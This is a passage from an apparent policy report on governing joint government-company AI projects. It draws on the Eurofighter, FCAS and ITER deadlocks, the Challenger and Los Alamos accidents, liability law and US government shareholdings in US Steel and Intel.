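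Commercial and security decisions are also less clearly separate in AI. An enrichment plant can sell fuel for years without making a nuclear bomb more likely, as long as its technology and uranium stay under control. An AI model can do harm through ordinary use by paying customers, so releasing it is both the company's main commercial decision and one of its main safety decisions. Leaving releases to the company's board would put much of the danger outside the governments' veto, but requiring the governments' consent for every release would leave the board little to decide without permission. The founders could instead require consent only when a model passes a danger threshold they have defined in advance, with outside evaluators deciding whether it has.

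## Eurofighter, FCAS and ITER: deadlock among partners

Urenco's governments reserved their vetoes for a list of security matters. But Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, which have developed the Eurofighter Typhoon combat aircraft together since the mid-1980s, need each other's agreement even to upgrade it. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a newer project of France, Germany and Spain, lost its planned fighter aircraft in June 2026 because the companies could not agree on how to build it together. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France, has survived several deadlocks but is about 18 years behind its original schedule.

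### Eurofighter's four vetoes

A NATO agency manages the Eurofighter contracts for the four governments, but it cannot make major decisions for them. All four must agree before a joint upgrade goes ahead, according to *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Britain's BAE Systems and companies from the other three countries build the aircraft through one consortium, and a second consortium supplies the engine. The countries share the work in proportion to the number of aircraft each buys, and each has its own final assembly line.

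The governments aim to decide within 40 working days but have found this target hard to meet. When every member must answer, delays are common even if each is fairly punctual. If each government met the target four times out of five, independently of the others, all four would meet it only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

The partners also wanted different things. In 2008–09 the Royal Air Force flew its Typhoons for 10,000 hours, while none of the other three countries reached 4,000. Britain urgently wanted the aircraft, designed mainly for air combat, to attack ground targets too, but the others had less need for this.

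Two upgrades give a rough idea of how much time consensus added. Britain requested a ground-attack upgrade for its own early aircraft in June 2004 and had it ready for combat about four years later, in July 2008. The four countries requested a joint upgrade for later aircraft in April 2005, and in 2011 the National Audit Office expected the first deliveries in June 2012, more than seven years after the request. Industry had taken a year to produce an acceptable proposal, and all four governments had to agree on the use of test aircraft. But the joint upgrade was bigger, at £445 million compared with £119 million, so consensus probably doesn't account for all three extra years.

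By 2011 Britain expected to spend £20.2 billion on developing and building 160 Typhoons. This was 20% more than it had approved for 232, and the cost per aircraft had risen by 75%.

### Engineering, budgets or votes?

Much of the Eurofighter's delay came from engineering. The aircraft entered British service 54 months late, and the Ministry of Defence attributed 32 of those months to complex technology and 22 to problems with the collaboration. Slow decisions by governments caused only part of the 22-month delay, which also resulted from inefficient management and contracts.

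The National Audit Office found that each Typhoon cost about as much to produce as comparable aircraft, so part of the cost overrun came from an original estimate that was too low. Britain then bought fewer aircraft, which raised the development cost per aircraft. The auditors attributed £2.2 billion of a £3.5 billion cost increase to collaboration, obligations to partners and difficult technology, but could not separate their effects.

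However, the auditors thought that rigid rules for sharing work among the partners had made the technical problems worse, and governments usually insist on such rules as a condition of paying. The need for agreement therefore seems to have caused a substantial minority of the delay directly and some of the rest indirectly.

Decisions on Typhoon required unanimity between countries, but they also faced an obstacle inside the British government. The official responsible for Typhoon could not give orders to the people who controlled its budgets. A government's sole representative on a hybrid AI body could have the same problem if they have to persuade several ministries before each vote.

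### Dassault and Airbus

France and Germany launched FCAS in 2017 to replace the French Rafale and the Eurofighters that Germany and Spain fly. Dassault, which makes the Rafale, led work on the new fighter, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain. Indra, a Spanish electronics company, coordinated Spain's part in the wider programme. The three countries were to share the work roughly equally, which gave Airbus about two thirds of the work on the fighter.

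Dassault argued that it could not lead with a third of the work and no power to overrule its partner. It wanted to choose suppliers and settle design disputes itself, since it would have to answer for the finished aircraft. Airbus wanted the companies to remain equal partners, as the governments had agreed. Germany and Spain were paying for most of the project and did not want their engineers to become Dassault's subcontractors. Both arguments are reasonable. A single lead decides faster and is easier to hold responsible, but the other partners may end up paying to improve a competitor's skills.

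No allocation of votes between the two companies could have settled this. With one vote per country, Airbus would have won every dispute by two to one. Requiring both companies to agree would have given each a veto. With only two blocs, any voting rule either lets one dominate or lets both block. A hybrid body of one government and one company would have the same problem, which is a good reason to give outside experts real votes.

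The companies had argued about this in public since at least 2021, and the dispute intensified in 2025. That July, press reports said Dassault wanted about 80% of the work on the fighter, and its chief executive, Éric Trappier, called for clearer leadership. The French and German governments hoped to settle the matter by the end of the year but failed. On 8 June 2026 they said they had agreed to abandon the joint fighter because of disagreements between the companies, according to *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*, an AFP report on Space War. The fighter was a $115bn programme, according to *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme* (Singsit, 2026).

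The governments were paying for the aircraft but could not make the companies cooperate. An official at the Élysée, the French president's office, said the Germans thought it was impossible to put more pressure on the companies. A clearer lead might not have saved the project, though, because the governments' needs also differed. France wanted an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany did not need either.

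Both sides had alternatives. Trappier insisted that Dassault could build the fighter alone, and the French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament that almost all of the €2.5 billion already invested would help France continue until 2040. A partner that expects to keep most of what it has gained has little reason to compromise. An AI company would be in a similar position if it could keep its model weights, staff and chips after a breakdown.

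The partners soon turned to separate projects. Within days, Airbus had formed a group called Team Gen 6 with seven other German companies and several Spanish ones, according to *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse* (Singsit, 2026). By late October, Airbus was also interested in the fighter that Britain, Japan and Italy are developing, according to *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (Euronews, 2026). France has decided to develop its own fighter, according to *Rafale* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), an article in a Greek aviation magazine.

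### ITER's votes

ITER's members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community. All of them are public authorities, so ITER is not a hybrid body. But like a frontier AI project, it is developing an expensive technology that nobody fully understands yet.

ITER's first deadlock was over where to build it, before the organization existed. By December 2003 the negotiators were stuck between a site in France and one in Japan, and they did not agree on France until June 2005. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) describes what Japan received in return. Europe and Japan would each contribute €339 million to joint fusion work in Japan. Europe would also let Japanese suppliers provide part of its own contribution, worth about 10% of the construction costs, and support a Japanese candidate for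 Director-General, ITER's chief executive. The deal ended the deadlock but restricted the choice of leader, and Japan named the first two Directors-General.

A council of ITER's seven members meets twice a year. The Official Journal's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) sets different rules for different decisions.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
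| Director-General, total budget, cost shares, new members | All seven must agree |
| Annual budget, accounts, senior staff | Consensus if possible, otherwise a weighted vote |
| Compliance with French safety and environmental law | As for the annual budget, but Europe must also consent |

Forethought gives Europe's weight in ITER as about 45%, but this is its share of the construction costs (5/11). Draft voting rules that the negotiators endorsed in 2006 gave Europe three of the nine votes during construction and each of the other six members one. A proposal needed six votes to pass, so Europe could not block one that all the other members supported. Europe's Banzhaf index under these rules is about 38%, and each other member's is about 10%.

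The draft changed the voting weights for the period after construction. Europe, Japan and the United States, the three biggest contributors, would then have 12 of the 20 votes. A proposal would need 11 votes and the support of at least four members, so the three could not pass one without a fourth member.

ITER's members also have power that does not depend on votes. They provide more than 80% of construction resources as parts and staff instead of cash. The negotiators divided the parts into about 90 packages, and each member buys its share through its own "domestic agency", usually from its own industry. If one member delivers a part late, the others may have to wait, and a council vote can't make the part arrive sooner. Something similar could happen in an AI project if one partner supplied the chips, another the electricity and a third the staff.

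### A Director-General with more authority

The ITER agreement requires an independent assessment of the project's management every two years. In 2013 the assessment team, led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) describes the team's 11 recommendations, which included replacing the Director-General, Osamu Motojima, and cutting the number of senior managers. The team also told the council to start acting like a board of directors.

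An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. Robert Iotti, the council's chairman, said the difference in 2014 was the council's attitude. In February it unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to ITER (2014). Unanimity evidently did not prevent reform once all the members wanted it. The members were also under pressure from the US Congress, where the senator in charge of the relevant budget was threatening to remove the $150 million the government had requested for ITER.

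Motojima had limited control over his managers. The council appointed one deputy director-general from every member, according to ITER's *Council takes important technical and managerial decisions*. Motojima said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the most qualified people regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had the power to do so but was not always willing to resist political pressure. In either case, his formal authority was not enough, and in a December 2013 presentation he asked the council for more authority (Motojima 2013).

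His successor, Bernard Bigot, took the job in 2015 on the condition that he have full authority over the whole project, as he explains in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*. He set up an executive project board, where his managers and the heads of the domestic agencies met at least once a month. The agencies remained legally separate, but he gave them the same standing as his own departments. Bigot estimated that each day spent waiting for a design or procurement decision cost more than $1 million, according to E&E News' *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on*.

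The ITER reform moved many engineering decisions from the members to one executive, but decisions such as the total budget still needed unanimity. This division seems sensible, because the members had already agreed to build the reactor and mostly disagreed about how to do it. The same remedy would have been harder to apply to FCAS, because its partners were arguing about which company should have the authority.

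### Schedule and cost after the reforms

ITER's members originally expected to spend €5 billion and start the reactor in 2016. In 2016, while Bernard Bigot was director-general, the council endorsed a schedule with a first test of the machine in December 2025 and full fusion operation in 2035. By 2023 the official cost estimate was more than €20 billion, according to Scientific American.

ITER abandoned that schedule too. Its 2024 baseline postponed the start of research to 2034 and full fusion operation to 2039, and added about €5 billion to the cost. The pandemic was partly responsible, but ITER had also found serious defects in major components. Sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel did not fit together properly, and corrosion had cracked some cooling pipes. Giving the Director-General more authority could not have repaired these parts, although closer supervision of the suppliers might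 have caught the faults earlier.

The slip in ITER's start date from 2025 to 2034 overstates the delay after the reforms, because ITER now plans to start with a more complete machine. The date for full fusion operation is a fairer comparison, and it slipped by four years between 2016 and 2024. In the previous eight years, the expected completion date had slipped by six years, from 2019 to 2025. This is weak evidence that the reforms helped, because the milestones are different and nobody knows what would have happened under the old management.

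### Ways out of a deadlock

Appointing a lead partner is the simplest way to end arguments between equals, but Comsat's partners found that a lead can favour its own interests. This risk is smaller if the lead controls only the engineering. In an AI project, the company could decide how to train a model while somebody else ran the safety tests. It is usually safer to delegate power to a chief executive who works for the whole body than to one of the partners, as long as the partners cannot fill the senior posts with their own people.

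A deadline does little unless something happens when it passes. Missing Eurofighter's 40-day target had no apparent consequence. Under ITER's draft rules, the chair could send members a written proposal between meetings, and a member who did not reply within 30 days would count as agreeing, provided the council's secretary had confirmed that the member received it. Decisions that required unanimity still needed written agreement from every member. A hybrid AI body could count silence as agreement when buying computers but require every member's written agreement to share model weights. This would be more cautious than Intelsat's rule, under which the voting threshold fell after 60 days.

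ITER's dispute procedure is fairly weak. If talks fail, either side can ask the council's chair to mediate, or another member's representative if the chair's own country is involved. The mediation meeting must begin within 30 days and finish within another 60, and the mediator then recommends a solution. Arbitration follows only if both sides agree, so a member that benefits from delay can refuse.

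Binding arbitration would work better for disputes about money and contracts, such as who should pay for a faulty part, than for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Lawyers have no special knowledge of AI safety, and a model could be out of date before they finished. But the partners could ask a standing technical panel to settle narrower questions within days, such as whether the evaluators had tested the right version of the model.

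If an ITER member cannot deliver a part and cannot agree on a recovery plan with the Director-General, it must pay for ITER to obtain the part, including the administrative costs. ITER gets the part without expelling the member. An AI project could apply the same rule to a partner that promised a data centre and failed to build it.

Leaving ITER altogether is harder. No member could give notice during the agreement's first ten years, Europe, as the host, cannot withdraw, and a member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction costs. These terms make a threat to leave less credible than Dassault's was, but they can also trap members in a failing project. American senators still threatened to withhold their country's annual payment.

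Two equal owners of a company often use a "shotgun clause" to end a deadlock. One owner names a price for a half share, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. Suppose each half of an AI project is worth $50 billion to both owners. If the first owner names $40 billion, the other can buy and gain $10 billion, so the first has a reason to name a fair price. But if the other owner can't raise $40 billion, it has to sell at a $10 billion loss. A rich government could therefore use the clause to buy a company's share for less than it is worth, and a rich company could do the same to a small government.

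An independent valuation would be fairer when one partner has much more money than the other, but it would leave open who may own the weights. A government might refuse to let the company keep a dangerous model without supervision, and the company might refuse to sell a model that the government could use for surveillance. The founders would need to agree on who may own the weights, and who guards them during the sale, before the first dispute.

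## Challenger and the Los Alamos waste drum: who answered for wrong safety decisions

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA and one of its rocket contractors settled a safety dispute over the space shuttle Challenger in less than six hours. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board. In February 2014 a wrongly packed drum of radioactive waste from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory burst in an underground repository in New Mexico.

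In both cases, a company did the work and supplied the safety evidence, and government officials relied on that evidence. A frontier AI project would probably divide the work the same way. Neither accident involved a public-private body, though, because the companies worked under government contracts and shared no board with officials.

### The call before the launch

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold. On the afternoon before the launch, the company's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past a seal on that flight.

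The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, reconstructed the evening from testimony. At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol raised its concern with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. One of them, Judson Lovingood, thought the company was recommending a delay and suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

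A larger call began at 8:45. After the engineers presented their charts, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed their reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

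Hardy's promise gave Thiokol a veto in practice, and NASA never overruled it. Thiokol withdrew it.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the break lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised the managers were not listening. Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then agreed to recommend launching without polling the engineers.

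At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued for a delay during the break and did again after the call, when the NASA managers told him it was not his concern.

Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure NASA had applied. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said Hardy's remark made little difference to him. But Thiokol had reasons to please NASA: the two were negotiating a new contract at the time, and analysts put Thiokol's revenue from NASA at $300 million to $400 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

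A safety veto offers little protection if managers with a commercial interest can withdraw it in half an hour. A hybrid body could require new written evidence and the signatures of the engineers who raised an objection before anyone withdraws it. If the engineers still disagreed, the decision would go to the full body with both opinions attached.

### Proving danger instead of safety

Before a launch, contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until several days later.

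Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the cold made the launch unsafe. Hot gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F as well as on a colder one. Boisjoly had seen more soot after the colder flight, but he had no data to measure how much the cold worsened the leak. Mulloy could point to two tests in which O-rings had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Under the normal rule, which required engineers to show that a launch was safe, the same gaps in the data would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

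Like a voting threshold, the burden of proof implies a value for *R*, the harm of a missed stop relative to a false one. Anyone who stops a launch only when the probability of danger reaches *p* is acting as if *R* were (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Certainty of danger required for a stop | Implied harm of a disaster, compared with a delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as bad |
| 10% | 9 times as bad |
| 50% | Equally bad |
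| 95% | One nineteenth as bad |

Boisjoly quoted a colleague's view that they had to prove the danger "beyond a shadow of a doubt". If that means 95% certainty, the managers were acting as if a delay were 19 times as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, which none of them believed. They ended up with this standard because they treated launching as the default and the objection as the claim that needed proof.

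AI evaluators are likely to face the same difficulty, since a few worrying test results rarely prove that a model will cause harm. The founders of a hybrid body can set the standard of proof in advance by writing the question that members vote on. The same evidence could lead members to block a release if they are asked "Has the company shown that this model is safe enough to release?" and to allow it if they are asked "Has anyone shown that it is dangerous?"

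### The officials who did not know

Four officials could have stopped the launch or advised against it with some authority: Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, launch director Gene Thomas, and Kennedy Space Center director Richard Smith. All four told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas was not in the chain of officials who approved launches, and he did not pass this information on.

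Mulloy argued that the problem was for his level to resolve. NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, so nobody needed permission for an exception, and managers settled many technical problems without involving Aldrich. This explanation is plausible, but accepting it would let the people who had missed a danger decide whether their superiors heard about it.

In July 1985, after a seal failed on another flight, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on future launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the readiness paperwork for Challenger, several inches thick, did not mention the O-ring problem.

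The commission thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known, though officials naturally say such things after a disaster. An easy remedy is to send every safety objection to every voting member before a vote, even if the person who made it has since withdrawn it.

### What Challenger cost Thiokol

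The contract let NASA cut Thiokol's fee by $10 million for an accident that destroyed a shuttle or killed its crew. NASA would have had to show that the joint did not meet the contract's specifications, according to *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. NASA also considered making Thiokol replace the lost boosters and the shuttle itself.

In its defense, Thiokol could have argued that the temperature specifications were ambiguous, that NASA had accepted the design and was already paying to improve it, or even that NASA had used economic pressure to get the launch recommendation. NASA feared that a long lawsuit would delay the shuttle's return to flight, so it settled.

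Thiokol gave up the $10 million "voluntarily". In return, NASA agreed not to conclude formally that the company was responsible or liable, although NASA officials told GAO they had considered Thiokol culpable throughout the negotiations. NASA reimbursed an estimated $505 million for the redesign and recovery work but paid no profit on it.

Even after the deduction, the maximum profit under the contract rose from $84.4 million to $86 million because there was much more work to do, but it fell from about 14% to 6% of estimated costs. At the 6.2% rate that NASA paid for other work soon after the accident, the redesign would have earned Thiokol about $31 million, so doing it without profit probably cost the company more than the $10 million deduction. But Thiokol avoided its largest risk, losing NASA's business.

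The families of four crew members settled for more than $750,000 each without going to court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Challenger Families Get Settlement*. Thiokol paid 60% and the government the rest, and neither admitted negligence. TIME's *Space Out of Court Settlement* pointed out that a trial could have cost Thiokol more and that the company would probably have sued the government in turn. The family of a fifth astronaut, Ronald McNair, settled its lawsuit against Thiokol in May 1987. The terms were secret and the court sealed the records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

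Jane Smith, the widow of Challenger's pilot, sued Thiokol, the government and Mulloy. She settled with Thiokol but lost against the other two. Her husband was a Navy officer, and under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, *Feres v. United States*, members of the armed forces and their families cannot sue the government over injuries incident to military service. In *Smith v. United States* (Roney, 1989), an appeals court held that the same rule protected Mulloy, although he was a civilian. Congress had also passed a law in November 1988 that made the government, not its employees, the only defendant in claims of ordinary negligence over the employees' official work. The law applied to past cases.

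No court ever ruled on whether Thiokol or Mulloy had been negligent. In *Accountability*, Boisjoly said he was suing Thiokol for a billion dollars partly because he thought there had been "zero accountability to date". The Rogers Commission had published the testimony and named the people who made the decisions, which the settlements did not do. A hybrid body's founders could require a public investigation of any serious accident and forbid members to trade away its conclusions in a settlement.

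### An independent authority after Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to assess the damage, but the mission's managers did not pursue their requests. The accident report on NASA's website says the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, "a reversal of the usual requirement". The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another crew of seven.

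NASA safety staff attended the relevant meetings but asked few questions. When asked about the images, the most senior safety official at headquarters deferred to the programme's managers. Adding a safety representative to a committee evidently does little if that person depends on the other members for information and has no decision of their own to make.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* proposed an independent technical authority to solve this. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, according to Warwick of FlightGlobal. The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for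 cost or schedule.

This would at least have prevented Mulloy from waiving his own launch constraint, but it might not have stopped the Challenger launch. NASA had no rule about joint temperature to waive, so the authority would have had to know about the dispute and treat the cold as a reason to check the boosters again.

NASA set up the authority before flying again in 2005. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef. But a critique of the return to flight, also on SpaceRef, argued that NASA tended to turn requirements that proved difficult into "goals", which taught people that nothing was mandatory. NASA later divided the authority's role among engineering, safety and medical officials who report outside the programmes they check.

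The arrangement has lasted two decades, but it is under strain. NASA's outside safety panel named technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges in its 2025 annual report. The panel also warned that buying flights as a commercial service blurs who is accountable for safety, and that budget cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. Those cuts matter because technical authority cannot check much without enough engineers of its own.

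In 2024, five thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts on board. NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people about the argument over whether the astronauts should return in the capsule. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). One person compared dissent to "pushing a rock uphill".

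This time NASA chose caution and brought the capsule back empty. Another thruster failed on the way down, and losing one more would have killed anyone inside. The astronauts had a safe alternative, a SpaceX capsule. Challenger's managers arguably had one too, since they could have waited for a warmer day.

The Starliner investigators traced part of the problem to NASA's wish to have two companies that could carry astronauts, which made it accept more risk from Boeing. A government that shares control of an AI project could become similarly attached to it. The Starliner report placed responsibility clearly, at least in words. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that Boeing had built the capsule but NASA had accepted it and launched the crew. He promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details when reporters asked what that would involve.

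### The drum from Los Alamos

The Los Alamos accident began with a procedure rather than a decision at a meeting. Since 2006 a joint venture called Los Alamos National Security had run the laboratory for the Department of Energy. Its owners were the University of California, the engineering company Bechtel and two smaller industrial partners. The university and Bechtel shared control of the board, and the university chose the chairman. The government owned the laboratory, paid the costs, and supervised the venture through a contract and an on-site office, but it had no vote on the board.

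Workers at the laboratory were repacking old waste that contained nitrate salts, which can feed a fire, and they needed to mix it with an absorbent. The laboratory's own specialists had recommended a mineral absorbent, but the written procedure specified an organic one, and the workers used cat litter made from wheat, which can burn. The mixture heated up until the drum burst on 14 February 2014 in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the government's repository deep in a salt bed. Some plutonium and americium escaped to the surface, and several workers received small doses of radiation.

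The department's investigators concluded that the accident was preventable and blamed the laboratory for not developing and reviewing its procedures properly. They also criticised the department's own supervision. Several people had approved the procedure without catching the mistake. Committee members who all rely on one evaluation report could miss an error in the same way.

The repository did not accept waste again until 2017. The department paid for the recovery, but it withheld most of the venture's fee for the year and took back a contract extension the venture had already earned. It later put the contract out to bid, and a new operator, which included the University of California as one of its three members, took over in 2018.

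New Mexico, which regulates hazardous waste at both sites, accused the department and its contractors of breaking their permits. The department settled by agreeing to pay for road, water and emergency projects in the state. Taxpayers in other states therefore helped to pay for a contractor's mistake.

The venture still lost more relative to its profit than Thiokol had, partly because of the type of contract. The department judged the venture's performance each year and set much of its fee accordingly, so it could cut the fee without first proving in court that the venture had broken a specification. According to GAO, NASA moved Thiokol to a similar contract after Challenger because it wanted more influence over the company's work.

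An AI project could put part of the company's annual payment at risk in the same way. But an official who voted for the release in question should not decide the payment, because punishing the company would mean admitting their own part in the error.

### Who the law protects

American law protects most of the people who would sit on a hybrid AI body, though each group for a different reason.

Officials have the strongest protection. Injured people generally have to sue the government instead of its employees, and the government is often immune too. It has allowed negligence suits against itself since 1946, except over "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve policy judgement. An official's vote to release a model would probably fall under this exception, because the official would be weighing safety against other public aims.

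The exception does not cover an official who ignores a specific requirement. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and the family said the government had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that its own rules required. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because officials had no discretion to skip a mandatory step. Founders of a hybrid body could use this distinction by writing a rule that members may not vote on a release until they have received certain test results. A release without those results would then be much easier to challenge in court.

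Companies can share some of the government's immunity. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch of his sinking helicopter. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any danger that it knew about and the government did not. Courts disagree about how far this defence extends beyond military equipment.

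The last condition is useful because it rewards a company for revealing bad news. With a hybrid body, the first condition could leave victims with nobody to sue. If officials approve a model's detailed design and the model then harms people, the company may argue that the government made the choice, and the government may be immune because that choice was a discretionary function.

Company directors rarely pay for their mistakes either. Courts presume that directors act in good faith and on reasonable information, and Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, allows companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness. The main exception is for directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court allowed a suit against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed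 three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Even then, insurers usually pay most of the settlement.

Nuclear companies have broader protection. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because suppliers would not build civilian reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and if the damage exceeds that coverage, all the operators contribute to a common fund. The law caps their total liability. For contractors such as the Los Alamos venture, the Energy Department promises to pay claims by the public after a nuclear accident, even if the contractor was grossly negligent. Since 1988 the department has been able to fine contractors that break its nuclear safety rules.

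### The rules for AI developers

Frontier AI developers have no comparable indemnity. People harmed by a model must generally rely on state negligence and product liability law, and courts have not settled how these apply when a model acts in a way its developer did not intend or predict.

The specific rules mostly concern disclosure. California's law requires the incident reports that Gadinis describes, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. U.S. federal policy still relies on voluntary commitments.

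Under these rules a developer makes the decision and, in principle, pays for the harm. Joint control would weaken the link between deciding and paying, because officials would keep their immunity. The founders would have to decide who pays before the first vote, or leave the courts to decide after an accident.

### Does indemnity make people careless?

The economic case against indemnity is that it weakens a company's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and a $200 million test would cut its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The test prevents $500 million of harm on average, so the company should run it. If the company is worth $60 billion and could lose all of it in the accident, the test avoids an average loss to the company of $300 million, so it will probably pay for the test. With a full indemnity, the company saves nothing by running the test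 and has no financial reason to do so.

A company worth $20 billion would gain only $100 million from the test, so it would skip it with or without an indemnity. Liability is therefore a weak incentive for any company worth much less than the harm it could cause. Requiring the test would work better for both companies.

The opposite is true for individuals. If a committee member with $2 million in savings votes on 20 releases a year, and each carries a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would take everything, the member's chance of ruin within a year is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Few qualified people would take that risk for an official's salary. Those who did would have a strong reason to vote against every release, because people injured by a model are more likely to sue than people who never got to use one. Personal liability would therefore reduce missed stops, but mainly by causing a great many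 false stops.

Challenger and Los Alamos offer little evidence that indemnity itself causes carelessness. The 1988 law that protected Mulloy came almost three years after the launch, so he could not have relied on it. Thiokol's managers knew that an accident could cost the company part of its fee and expose it to lawsuits, and they still reversed their advice. They were probably more worried about the annoyed customer on the telephone than about a disaster they thought unlikely. At Los Alamos, the people who wrote and checked the procedure do not seem to have recognised any danger, so a larger penalty would hardly have helped unless it led the venture to hire better reviewers.

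The argument that nobody would serve without protection is stronger for individuals than for companies. Nuclear suppliers refused to build without it in 1957, but AI companies already release frontier models with no indemnity. A company that demanded indemnity as a condition of sharing control would be asking for more protection than it has now. It would have a fair claim to indemnity only for harm caused by the government's decisions, such as an order to release a model the company wanted to withhold.

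A reasonable compromise would indemnify members personally for honest mistakes, but not for hiding evidence or skipping a required step. The company would pay for harm up to a large fixed amount, and the state would cover the excess. As in *Boyle*, the company would lose the state's cover if it had failed to report a danger it knew about. Several AI companies could also share part of the cost, as reactor operators do, which would give each a reason to care about the others' safety.

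The indemnity should also cover stop decisions. An engineer on duty who halts a model in good faith may cost the company a lot of money over a false alarm. If the rules protect only the people who approve a release, that engineer will have a reason to wait for proof.

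## US Steel and Intel: a golden share and a passive stake

NASA and the Energy Department influenced their contractors mainly through contracts and fees. In 2025 the American government also began taking shares in companies. *The Trump administration is taking stakes in more companies* (Schatz, 2026) put the total at nearly $30 billion by September 2026. Two of the best-known deals, with US Steel and Intel, gave the government very different powers.

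| | US Steel | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | None | About 10% |
| What the government gave | Approval of a takeover | $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded |
| Seats on the board | One | None |
| Veto | Over listed decisions | None |
| Shareholder votes | Elects its own director | Follows the board, with exceptions |

### The consent of Donald J. Trump

The Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025 for nearly $15 billion. President Biden had blocked the sale, and Trump had promised to do the same. He approved it after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a golden share.

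The agreement is not public, according to the law firm Weil, but US Steel's charter is. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* lists the main reserved matters. The company needs written consent to:

- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad
- reduce its capital investment
- close production facilities before certain dates
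- buy competing American businesses, if the purchase is large enough to matter
- merge or consolidate with another company

The President can also stop the company from moving jobs overseas, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026).

Anything the company does without the required consent is "null and void". This rule works for a merger or a change of name, which have no effect unless the law recognises them. It would be much less useful against a transfer of an AI company's model weights, because voiding the transfer does not delete the copies.

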